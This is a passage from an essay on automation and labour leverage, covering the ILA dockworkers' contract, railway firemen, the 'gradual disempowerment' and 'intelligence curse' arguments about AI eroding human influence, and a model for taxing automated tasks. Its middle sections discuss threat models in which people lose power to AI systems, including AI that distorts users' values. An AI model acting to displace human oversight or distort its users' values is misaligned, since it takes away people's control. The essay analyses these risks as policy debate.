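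If the ILA suspects a violation, it can demand an independent audit. A terminal that has broken the technology rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the ILA may withhold labour, despite its general promise not to strike during the contract.

### The cranes at Norfolk

The Virginia Port Authority is adding 36 semi-automated yard cranes at Norfolk under a $150 million order. In August 2025 the ILA sued the authority, alleging that it had ignored the contract's requirement to consult the union. The complaint described Virginia as "the most resistant" port on either coast to the new technology terms, as quoted in The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation*.

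The case depended partly on whether the contract bound the authority, which argued that it was not the dockworkers' employer. Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions, so a separate operating company employs the dockworkers and belongs to USMX. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, mainly for technical reasons, and left the union free to file again, according to Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. The ruling did not settle whether the cranes broke the contract. Six more cranes arrived in November, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026).

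The union had done better in Charleston, South Carolina, where its dispute was with shipping lines that the contract did bind. In July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the union's lawsuit over work at the port was lawful (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). The ILA told its members they could now claim the jobs at any new terminal in its territory.

The daily penalty is unlikely to stop a determined employer. At $10,000 a day, a terminal would pay $3.65 million a year, and the penalties would take 41 years to equal the cost of Virginia's cranes. If the cranes saved more than $3.65 million a year in wages, the employer could keep paying the penalty. The threat to withhold labour is a much stronger deterrent.

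### Whether automated terminals do better

Both sides exaggerate the evidence on productivity. The ILA told members that automated terminals around the world "consistently lag behind". *Robots On the Loading Dock* credits Rotterdam's automated cranes with a 40% gain over conventional terminals, but it also reports that remote-controlled ship-to-shore cranes there move up to 30 containers an hour, against 25 to 28 for manual ones, a gain of at most 20%. The New York Sun blames union staffing rules for the fact that New York and New Jersey move about 58 containers an hour while some Asian ports move 79 to 113. These rates are far higher than one Rotterdam crane can manage, so they presumably count several cranes. A port that assigns more cranes to each ship will score higher with or without automation.

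Broader studies find savings in labour more often than gains in speed. In *Container Port Automation* (2021), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consultancy McKinsey, in *The future of automated ports* (2018), reported that automation had cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but had lowered productivity by 7% to 15%. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that American ports reported varied effects. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of automation, because ports with expensive labour or little land have the most reason to automate. For example, automated yard cranes can stack containers closer together, which helps a cramped terminal more than one with room to expand.

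Two reports from 2022 reached opposite conclusions about jobs at the same two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, writing for the employers' association, found that paid dockworker hours had grown by 31.5% there since 2015, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. The Economic Roundtable, a research group whose report the dockworkers' union funded, calculated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year. Both could be right. If a terminal handles 50% more cargo and needs 12% fewer hours per container, its total hours rise by 32%, but it would have needed even more workers without the machines.

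The rule of one operator per crane probably adds little to the price of shipping. Suppose one person could run four yard cranes, each moving 15 containers an hour. At the current top wage of $54 an hour, labour would cost 90 cents a move. With one operator per crane, it would cost $3.60, which is $2.70 more. Benefits and overtime would increase the difference, but it would still be small compared with the value of most containers' contents. Bans that prevent a terminal from expanding or working faster could cost much more, but that cost is hard to estimate because the evidence on productivity is mixed.

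### The waste objection and the diesel firemen

A staffing requirement can be wasteful even when it costs little. In the example, the terminal needs one operator for four cranes but has to employ four. It could pay the other three their full wages to stay at home. The terminal and its customers would be no worse off, and the three operators would get their working days back. If the purpose is to protect the workers' income, the unnecessary work only uses up their time. A critic can therefore accept that dockworkers deserve a share of the gains from automation and still object to requiring unnecessary work in return.

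The ILA has itself accepted payment in place of work. Before containers, dockworkers loaded cargo piece by piece. In November 1960 arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Employers still pay this "container royalty". Later charges for healthcare, holidays and other benefits have raised the total on most container cargo to $5.60 a ton.

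American railways kept the job instead. A steam locomotive needed a fireman to feed the fire and tend the boiler. A diesel has no fire, but in 1937 the railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on all but the lightest diesels. The union argued that he watched the track and could help if the driver fell ill, much as pilots' unions now argue for a second pilot. The railways called this featherbedding, or paying people for unnecessary work. In 1962 a presidential commission agreed that diesels in freight and yard service did not need firemen. Another crew member often rode in the cab of a freight train anyway and could keep a lookout, so the railways already had a cheaper safeguard.

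In August 1963, with a national rail strike hours away, Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Long-serving firemen could generally stay until they left or retired, while the newest lost their jobs with severance pay. The award was temporary, and the dispute continued until 1972. The union then agreed to let the job disappear gradually as firemen left, keeping it only as a role in training future drivers. The unions' greatest strength was their threat to stop the country's trains, but this threat also gave Congress a reason to take the decision away from them.

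### Which terms protect other people

Parts of the port contract do protect people outside the union. ILA mechanics inspect chassis, the wheeled frames on which trucks carry containers. A damaged chassis may bring a container into the port but may not take one out until the chassis has been repaired. The list of major damage includes worn brakes and cracked frames, so the rule protects other drivers. Mechanics also look for containers with severed corner posts, which could endanger a ship's crew. A shipping line may overrule them and put a container back into service, but it pays $1,000 if the union later proves that the container needed repair, and $2,000 if the violation was wilful.

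Reserving the inspection for ILA members protects their jobs, but other drivers would also benefit if a trained inspector from outside the union checked the same brakes. The union could fairly reply that inspectors are more willing to hold back an urgent shipment when their employer cannot easily fire them. That is a safety reason to protect inspectors, but it does not apply to yard crane operators.

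The bans on full automation and remote ship-to-shore cranes do not depend on safety. Employers must describe the safety effects of any technology they propose, but even proof that remote cranes prevented injuries would not allow a terminal to use them before October 2030. *Robots On the Loading Dock* lists better safety among the advantages of such cranes. The case for human operators in the yard, given in an appendix to the contract, is that they can match the precision of automation when they have cameras and sensors. If so, using human operators instead of automation neither reduces precision nor improves it.

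The American rule on train crews is at least based on safety. In 2013 a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum of two people per train in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 for lack of evidence that it would improve safety, and tried again after a court overturned the withdrawal. Its final rule, issued in April 2024, requires two people, with exceptions. A railway that wants to use one can apply by submitting a risk assessment, which lets it present evidence that the second person is unnecessary. Railways still challenged the rule in court. The rule's history also shows how much a legal requirement can depend on who runs the agency.

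### Required work and needed work

In October 2024 the dockworkers had leverage because ships could not unload without them. A small group can have the same power. In November 2026 about 250 watchmen, who check trucks and employees at the gates of the Los Angeles and Long Beach ports, were negotiating a new contract. They made up roughly 2% of the dock workforce, but employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The employers reached a deal later that month. Long Beach already has a terminal where autonomous cranes and trucks replace human operators, so automating most of a port's work can still leave a few people able to disrupt it. The watchmen would have less power if automatic gates like those at Mobile could do their job.

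A yard crane operator whose crane could run without her is in a weaker position. If she refuses to work, the terminal can still physically move containers and loses only its permission to do so. Her refusal therefore hurts the employer only if someone enforces the contract. In Emerson's terms, the employer still has an alternative to her, but the contract forbids or penalises using it.

An arbitrator or a court may enforce the contract, but the harshest sanction for breaking it is a strike, which works only while the terminal still needs other dockworkers. Ship-to-shore crane drivers therefore help protect the yard operators' jobs, so the ban on remote ship-to-shore cranes may matter more to the union than the broader ban on full automation. Remote drivers could still strike, but an employer could more easily replace them with people in another office or, eventually, with software.

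Labor Notes reports that employers want automation partly to reduce the effect of strikes. A union's concessions are hard to reverse. The ILA had agreed to the semi-automated cranes that Virginia and New Jersey have used since 2014, and in 2025 it had to let them stay. On the West Coast, another union had accepted more automation. Its 2023 contract guaranteed a number of mechanics at automated terminals, but the union had less success in making up for its earlier concessions, according to S&P Global.

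Competition can also weaken terms workers have already won. In 2015 the ILA and USMX cut the combined charge on Caribbean cargo at several southern ports from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents, because the full charge made it harder for shipping lines using ILA labour to compete on those routes. Competition puts less pressure on the automation ban as long as the ban covers every major port on both coasts, since an importer in New Jersey has few convenient ways to avoid it.

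### What the extra time is worth

Supporters can answer that contracts and laws often outlast the conditions that produced them. Employers still pay the royalty from 1960, long after containers became the normal way to ship goods. But the royalty has survived partly because the union has remained strong enough to close the ports. Labor Notes reports that employers introduced a tonnage limit and kept half of the royalties above it until the 2025 settlement restored full payment.

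The firemen are better evidence for this reply, because their job lasted for decades after diesels removed its original purpose. A fireman who was 25 when the 1937 agreement was made was 60 when the union agreed to let the job die out, so the agreement could have protected him for almost his entire career. Customers and railways paid for that protection, but he avoided losing his trade in middle age.

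The port contract lasts only six years. A crane operator who was 58 when it began may be able to retire before it ends, but one who was 30 will be only 36. Her union could use the time to negotiate training or a royalty on automated cargo, or to lobby for a stronger law. A royalty would protect her income better than a required job if it continued after she lost her bargaining power, but employers can bargain royalties down too, as the reduced charges on Caribbean cargo show.

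The contract's wage progression formula carries over into future contracts, but its bans on full automation and remote ship-to-shore cranes end with it in September 2030. To keep them, the ILA will have to win them again, and by then Norfolk may have all 36 of its new cranes.

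## Proposals to keep human labour economically necessary

Dockworkers won their contract because ships could not unload without them. Citizens have similar but weaker leverage over their governments, which need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI did most of that work, a government could manage without most citizens' cooperation. Some researchers fear that governments would then stop looking after their citizens, and want to prevent this by keeping human labour valuable across the whole economy.

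### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The fullest account of this fear comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They do not suppose that an AI system seizes power or that AI systems conspire. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests tolerably well at present. People control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because these systems need human participation to thrive, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.
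2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Organisations that refuse to use it lose to those that do.
3. As human participation becomes unnecessary, implicit control disappears and explicit control weakens.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more aggressively.
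5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion.
6. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to fund education. Suppose an extra year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and raises a student's lifetime earnings by $60,000, of which the government takes 30% in tax. It gets back $18,000. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $20,000, the government gets back only $6,000, and a finance minister who cared only about revenue would stop funding the extra year. Parents could still vote to keep it, so the outcome depends largely on whether votes still constrain the government.

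Kulveit and colleagues think a state that lived mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give citizens a say, and that AI would give it unprecedented influence over their opinions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moves to automated processes. Officials would treat human deliberation as slow and expensive and delegate more of it, until people could no longer challenge the results. The British king is in a similar position today, since the tax authority collects money in his name but he has no say in how the government spends it.

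The weakest part of the argument is the claim that elected governments would stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need. A party that wins elections by funding schools has a reason to fund them whether or not they bring in tax revenue. Votes stop mattering only if elections become unfair or elected politicians lose power. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom work, partly because pensioners vote. A defender could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that those workers expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when it needs hardly any of them to work.

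Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios, in which each change makes the next one worse, for leaving out any meaningful opposition from people. Jedlička expects organised resistance and major conflict, some of it before the technology arrives, because people react to what they think AI will do. English kings, for example, lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and concluded that simultaneous pressure from several directions would make this hard. People are at least hearing about the danger early, since CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought it to a general audience in October 2026. But resistance also takes leverage. The dockworkers went on strike while terminals still needed them, whereas a movement that formed after AI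 had taken over most work would have to rely on votes or force.

### The comparison with oil states

In their essays *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource, has little need for its citizens' taxes. Such states often do worse than others at raising living standards, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The intelligence curse would be the same pattern with AI in place of oil.

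Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so an oil state has some reason to develop other industries, and it still needs people to pump the oil, run the ministries and guard the borders. AI keeps improving and could eventually do those jobs too. They suggest watching where states get their money, because a large shift from income taxes towards taxes on AI companies would be a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country.

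Several countries fit the comparison. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president controls the oil money, and 109 of every 1,000 infants still died in 2010.

Norway is an exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and its people are among the healthiest, best educated and richest in the world. Yet Drago and Laine report that Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, close to the third that Congo gets from mining. The share of revenue therefore cannot explain why one country prospered and the other did not. Poverty may also cause reliance on resource revenue, because a poor country with few other industries has little else to tax.

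Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway still raises about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs its workers, so its example cannot show that good institutions would survive if that need disappeared.

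Oman is harder for the theory to explain, because it had neither democracy nor a diverse economy. From 1995 to 2014 it earned about as much per person from natural resources as Equatorial Guinea, a little over $8,000 a year. Each country had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. But Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by arguing that some rulers faced a threat of revolt and provided public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect with AI, since surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless.

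*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this variation when it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That mistake does not affect its practical conclusion that if governments may lose the incentive to share AI's profits, they should pass the necessary taxes while they still have it.

### What Drago and Laine propose

Augmentation, which means building machines to help people instead of replacing them, is an old idea. The American computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote about a "symbiosis" between people and computers in 1960. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues later argued that trying to build AI that outperforms people concentrates power in an engineering elite, and that developers should aim to support human creativity and cooperation. Drago and Laine want augmentation for another reason, to keep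 states and companies dependent on people.

Under these proposals, developers would build systems that leave part of the job to a person. For example, the software might plan and do most of the work while a person chooses the goals, supplies context and handles exceptions. The proposals would also spread AI widely through cheap open models, computers that people own, and models that small businesses train on their own knowledge. Eventually everyone would have an AI agent that follows their values and earns income for them. The law would bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

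Proposals to strengthen democracy include campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and software that gives officials a detailed picture of what voters want. A public fund could own part of the most automated companies and pay citizens a share of the profits. Another proposal is to improve defences against pandemics and cyber-attacks, out of fear that a catastrophe would lead governments to put all advanced AI under central control.

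Only some of these measures would make anyone need people's work.

| Proposal | Who would need people, and for what | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that augment workers | Employers, for whatever people add to the AI's work | AI that does as well alone |
| Models trained on private or local knowledge | Customers, for knowledge that only its owner has | A copy or another source |
| Ban on AI directors and owners | Companies, for a few legal roles | A change in the law |
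| Personal agents that earn income | Nobody, unless the agent needs its owner's judgement | An agent that can predict that judgement |
| Public wealth fund | Nobody, because it shares out income | Not applicable |
| Electoral reform | Politicians, for votes but not work | Unfair elections or powerless politicians |

Augmentation creates the broadest need for people, but an employer has no reason to pay for a person once an AI works better alone than with one, as in some of the medical trials. Drago and Laine accept that augmentation is not "an infinitely durable fix". They want to make it last longer so that people have time to acquire a stake in the AI economy and respond politically.

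A person's presence also does not guarantee human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, warns that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone even if the AI distorts its users' values or view of reality. The economy would still need those workers, but their work might no longer reflect what they would want without that distortion.

People can charge for private knowledge only while no one else has it. Suppose a plumber is the only person who knows where a town's old pipes run, and she trains a model on her notes. As long as she controls the model, the town has to pay her or her agent. If another company copies the notes or scans the streets, the town no longer needs either of them.

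A ban on AI directors would legally require companies to have human ones, as aviation law requires a second pilot, but it would cover few people. If a country has 150 million workers and a million companies with five directors each, the rule protects at most one worker in 30. Those directors could also sign whatever their AI advisers recommended.

### Whether full automation is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, think augmentation will lose out to full automation. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In their view, societies have little choice over which technologies they develop. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in more than one place. Two men independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and two inventors filed patent papers for the telephone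 on the same day in 1876.

They concede that governments can hold back a technology that has good substitutes. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity. But they argue that restrictions fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage, as with nuclear weapons. Human cloning is an apparent exception, which they attribute to its benefits taking decades to arrive.

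Their main argument against augmentation is that a person limits how far a process can grow. A cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The limit is real, but how much it matters depends on how much human time each job takes. If each room needs h hours of human work, N people who each work T hours can clean at most

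N × T / h

rooms. A cleaner who spends 24 minutes on each room can do 20 in an eight-hour day, so a thousand rooms need 50 cleaners. If robots do the cleaning and a person spends one minute checking each room, two people can do almost all of them. The company would save little by getting rid of those two, so they might keep their jobs for a long time. But it has already got rid of the other 48, unless people want about 24 times as many clean rooms.

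Augmentation would have to keep many people necessary to preserve most people's leverage. Human work on that scale costs enough for a competitor to gain by removing it. A smaller human contribution can survive competition, but it makes only a few people necessary.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism* (2025), replies that people have steered technology before. The Aztecs made wheeled toys but not wheeled carts, so societies do not always adopt an efficient invention once they have it. His best example is solar power, which used to cost much more than coal but was sustained by subsidies and investment until mass production made it competitive. He argues that augmentation could also become cheaper and better as more people use it.

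The example of solar power shows that deliberate effort can create a substitute where none existed, which Barnett and colleagues do not allow for. But with augmentation, mass production can only make the software cheaper. It does not lower the worker's wage, which the policy is meant to preserve. A fully automated competitor also gets cheaper software and pays no wage, so augmentation can match it only where the worker adds at least as much value as she is paid.

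Drago also relies on the scarcity of talented AI researchers, who can influence what gets built by choosing whom to work for. Meta reportedly offered one of them $1 billion and had to add another $500 million before he accepted. But researchers have this leverage only over companies that cannot find somebody else, and it does not help cleaners or accountants. Drago jokes that Mechanize would not need to recruit if full automation were inevitable. This is unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who say openly that they want to bring it about sooner.

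Drago expects a large market for tools that keep people competitive, because people will pay to stay in the economy. They will, but a tool that lets one accountant do the work of five protects her partly by taking work from the other four. Drago admits the market would shrink if too many people lost their incomes, which is why he wants to build it now.

Recent evidence suggests there is less time than he estimated. He called augmentation clearly more useful than the agents of the day, but within about a year the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen steeply. Drago and Laine also cited the success of Cursor, a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents can now work with far fewer human approvals. Barnett and colleagues now look more accurate about most self-contained computer work. But they have shown only that full automation is likely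 to be available, and rules can still keep people in work. The two-pilot rule, for example, has for years required a second pilot who is unnecessary, at least on ordinary flights.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by advertising for software engineers. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building the personal AI models he recommends.

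### Whether it is desirable

Barnett and colleagues would welcome full automation even if people could delay it. They expect it to bring enormous wealth and medical advances that could greatly extend billions of lives. Delay therefore harms people, including those who die of diseases that a faster economy would have cured. The clerk who approves harmless payments wastes some money and time, but a rule that slowed medical research to protect jobs could lead to deaths.

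Mechanize's case depends on people receiving those benefits without wages. As Drago points out, Barnett himself had estimated about a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below what people need to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government payments and charity. Rich countries already redistribute a great deal, even though the wealthy would prefer to pay less.

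Those countries built their welfare states while they needed workers and soldiers, so that record is weaker evidence than it looks. It still shows that the wealthy do not always get what they want. But Barnett also warned that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case advanced AI could leave them worse off. The benefits of automation are a good reason to reject make-work, but they do not determine how fast to automate when nobody has yet secured everyone a share of them.

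### How quickly organisations can change

Competition may take longer to remove people than Barnett and colleagues expect. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that its effects will be limited to that slower pace. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but companies would still have to run clinical trials that take years.

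They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. If that gap lasts, people who can define a vague problem will remain valuable for longer than the Remote Labor Index suggests.

Slow adoption would give supporters of augmentation more of the time they want, but it would not make people permanently necessary, and Kapoor and colleagues would not want it to. They criticise people who treat existing jobs and procedures as fixed, and they want institutions to reform, which could include making drug trials faster. Some of those reforms would remove steps that now depend on people. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They think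 this has happened in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Change that is slow on average can also be rapid in particular places. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise while a new company starts with hardly any staff. How long the hospital keeps its workers then depends partly on its organisational habits and partly on whether the rules allow the new company to compete with it.

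### Ownership, votes and AI that represents people

Some critics accept that people could lose influence but doubt that jobs are the right thing to save. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and would no longer have to once AI made human labour obsolete. But it questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that reliably served their interests might give them more control over events than they have now. On this view, people need AI that represents their interests, and keeping them at work could even make that harder to achieve.

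Such an AI could invest for its owner, negotiate contracts and tell her how a new law would affect her. Even if she were no better than a machine at anything, she would need only a legal right to the income and an AI that did not secretly serve somebody else. The second condition is hard to meet because the company that built the AI might profit from steering her decisions.

A person who lives only on investments cannot replace them if a government seizes them or a fraudster steals them, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. Kulveit and colleagues make the related objection that redistribution shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state. If wages disappear, people will depend on the state to enforce property rights or pay benefits in order to survive, just when it has less need of their cooperation.

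Ownership also starts out unequal. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* observes that talent is currently hard to buy, which gives talented people without money bargaining power. If money could buy unlimited AI labour, people who already had capital would no longer need that talent. A public fund could spread ownership more evenly, but only if voters could stop later governments from raiding it. Norway's fund shows that a country that already has strong institutions can do this.

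Labour may therefore be most valuable as a way to obtain these other protections, as when New York's dockworkers used it to win their container royalty. While their work is still needed, citizens could demand a public fund, limits on AI in government, or a right to an AI adviser that answers only to them. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps, and augmentation is one too. Ten more years of useful work would help people far more if they owned part of the machines by the end.

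## Why firms cannot hold back alone: the automation tax and liability proposals

The researchers at Mechanize argue that competition will push people out of most work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, March 2026) shows why self-interest would not stop firms from replacing workers, even though workers are also customers and businesses that cut enough wages will sell less. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but most of the lost spending comes out of its rivals' sales.

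Their paper is about lost demand, not safety, but it states the objection from instability mathematically. It also leads to a specific remedy, a tax on each automated task.

### How each firm automates too much

Imagine N identical firms selling to the same customers. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost wages from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore removes

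ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

from the firms' combined sales. Because the firms divide those sales equally, the one that automated the task loses only ℓ/N.

Some tasks are easier to hand over than others. Once a firm has automated a share a of its work, fitting AI into the next task costs k × a. The firm stops when that cost equals what it gains from the task, s − ℓ/N, which happens at

a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at

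a = (s − ℓ) / k

Each firm therefore over-automates by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. This excess is zero for a monopolist, which has no rivals to hurt, and grows with the number of firms, N.

In this example, the wage is 1, the AI cost is 0.30 and k = 1. If displaced workers recover 30% of their wages and workers spend half their income in this market, then s = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.35. The last column below shows each firm's extra profit, averaged over all its tasks, compared with a market where nobody automates.

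| Firms | Share of tasks automated | Extra profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| One, or all deciding together | 35% | 0.061 |
| Two | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| Five | 63% | 0.022 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

With very many firms, competition doubles automation and wipes out the owners' gain from it. If ℓ were slightly larger, owners would be worse off than without AI. Workers lose 49% of their income instead of 24.5%. Both groups lose from the extra automation in this model, so it does not transfer money from workers to owners.

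### Why a promise does not hold

Suppose the five firms promise each other to stop automating at 35%. Each then gains 0.061 per task. If one firm goes up to 63%, its gain rises to 0.100, and the gain of each of the other four falls to 0.042. The incentive to break the promise is the same whether or not the others keep it, because the formula for a firm's most profitable level of automation does not include the other firms' choices.

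Firms also cannot easily see how much of a rival's work is automated. Even if they catch a firm cheating, that firm has already paid for its systems and is unlikely to rehire. An agreement that leaves some firms out is no more stable. If four of the five firms cooperate, they automate 42% of their work and gain 0.044 each, while the outsider stays at 63% and gains 0.081, so every firm would rather be the outsider.

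Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that collective bargaining meets the same obstacle. That is true of a deal between one firm and its workers, because the rivals who bear most of the loss are not part of the deal. The dockworkers' contract is a partial exception, because one union bargained with many employers at once and can punish a terminal that breaks the contract. The union thus provides the outside enforcement that the firms in the model lack.

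### A tax on each automated task

A tax raises the cost of automating each task, so it works without firms having to promise to hold back. The right rate equals the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals by automating a task, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 0.28 with five firms. The first task a firm automates is then worth 0.70 − 0.07 − 0.28 = 0.35, and the firm stops automating at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the costs their decisions impose on others (externalities).

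Who gains from the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue, which is 0.098 per task. If the government keeps it, each firm ends up 0.037 worse off than if nobody had automated. If the government returns it to firms in equal lump sums, each firm gets the full gain of 0.061, but displaced workers get nothing. Employers therefore have a reason to support the tax only if firms get the revenue back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on displaced workers. If retraining raised the share of wages these workers recover from 30% to 60%, ℓ would fall to 0.20 and the necessary tax to 0.16.

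More popular policies do less to limit automation in this model. A basic income adds the same amount to sales however much a firm automates, so it does not affect the decision. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Profit-sharing helps a little, but even if the five firms gave workers all their profits, they would still automate 58% of tasks. The founder of the Income To Support All Foundation, writing in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, accepts the paper's core idea but disputes its conclusion about basic income. That conclusion is narrower than the headlines suggest, because it covers only a basic income paid from general revenue. A government could instead fund one from the automation tax and keep the tax's effect on firms. A basic income would also protect people's living standards,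 which the tax alone does not.

The tax gives workers some leverage because it makes replacing them more expensive. The payment clerk could ask for up to 0.28 more before her company preferred to pay the tax. But the tax still leaves room for more automation when AI gets cheaper. If the cost of AI fell from 0.30 to 0.05, the joint optimum would rise from 35% to 60%, and the same tax would allow that much automation.

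A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals would never see, but it still has to decide what counts as an automated task. Suppose an agent prepares 200 payments a day and a clerk reviews eight of them. The company could avoid the tax on the other 192 by having the clerk click through those too. A badly defined automation tax would then reward approvals that catch almost no errors.

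Governments could start by taxing labour at the same rate as software and equipment, which needs no such definition. The effective American tax rate is 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), which draws on work by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. If we treat those rates as simple mark-ups, a worker who costs $100 before tax costs $125.50 after it, and a machine that costs $110 before tax costs $115.50 after it. The company buys the machine, although the worker is cheaper before tax. Equal rates would remove that distortion even if Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are wrong about demand.

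### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that displaced workers end up with less to spend. If they moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and ℓ would be negative. Each firm would then automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to evidence that workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting earnings losses, and they see little sign so far that AI will be different.

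Spending by owners reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If owners spent half their profits in the same market, the five firms would still automate 58% of tasks. The model also has no central bank, which is a more serious omission. If a central bank or a government replaced every dollar of lost spending as it disappeared, ℓ would be zero, and each firm's choice would match the joint optimum. They would certainly try to do this during a rapid wave of layoffs, but it is uncertain whether they could.

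The model also measures losses in money and leaves out changes in prices. When AI produces more per task, prices fall and the remaining wages buy more, so the losses in the table overstate the harm to living standards. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this. To test the model, they suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs in industries with many competitors, such as customer support, because ordinary models of competition predict that a cost-cutting technology raises profits. They say layoffs are not yet large enough for this pattern to appear.

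### If the shared loss is a loss of safety

The same formula applies to any loss that firms share, including a loss of safety. As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose five companies pay their suppliers through one bank, and each employs clerks to check the payments. A company that drops its clerks saves 70 cents per payment but adds 90 cents of expected fraud, which the bank recovers by raising its fees equally for all five. The company therefore saves 70 cents and pays 18 cents in higher fees. If all five drop their clerks, each saves 70 cents but pays 90, which leaves it 20 cents worse off. Yet a company that brought its clerks back alone would spend 70 cents to save 18.

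More generally, suppose automating a task causes a safety loss e and the firm bears a share b of it. The firm then automates (s − b × e)/k of its work, while the joint optimum is (s − e)/k. In the bank example, b is one fifth.

Nobody knows how large the loss e is, and it may be negative. In Anthropic's test, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Replacing those testers with the check reduces harm, so taxing the replacement would make people less safe. The loss may also vary across tasks. If a machine can take over the first nine tenths of a job harmlessly but not the last tenth, a flat tax per task discourages the harmless automation too.

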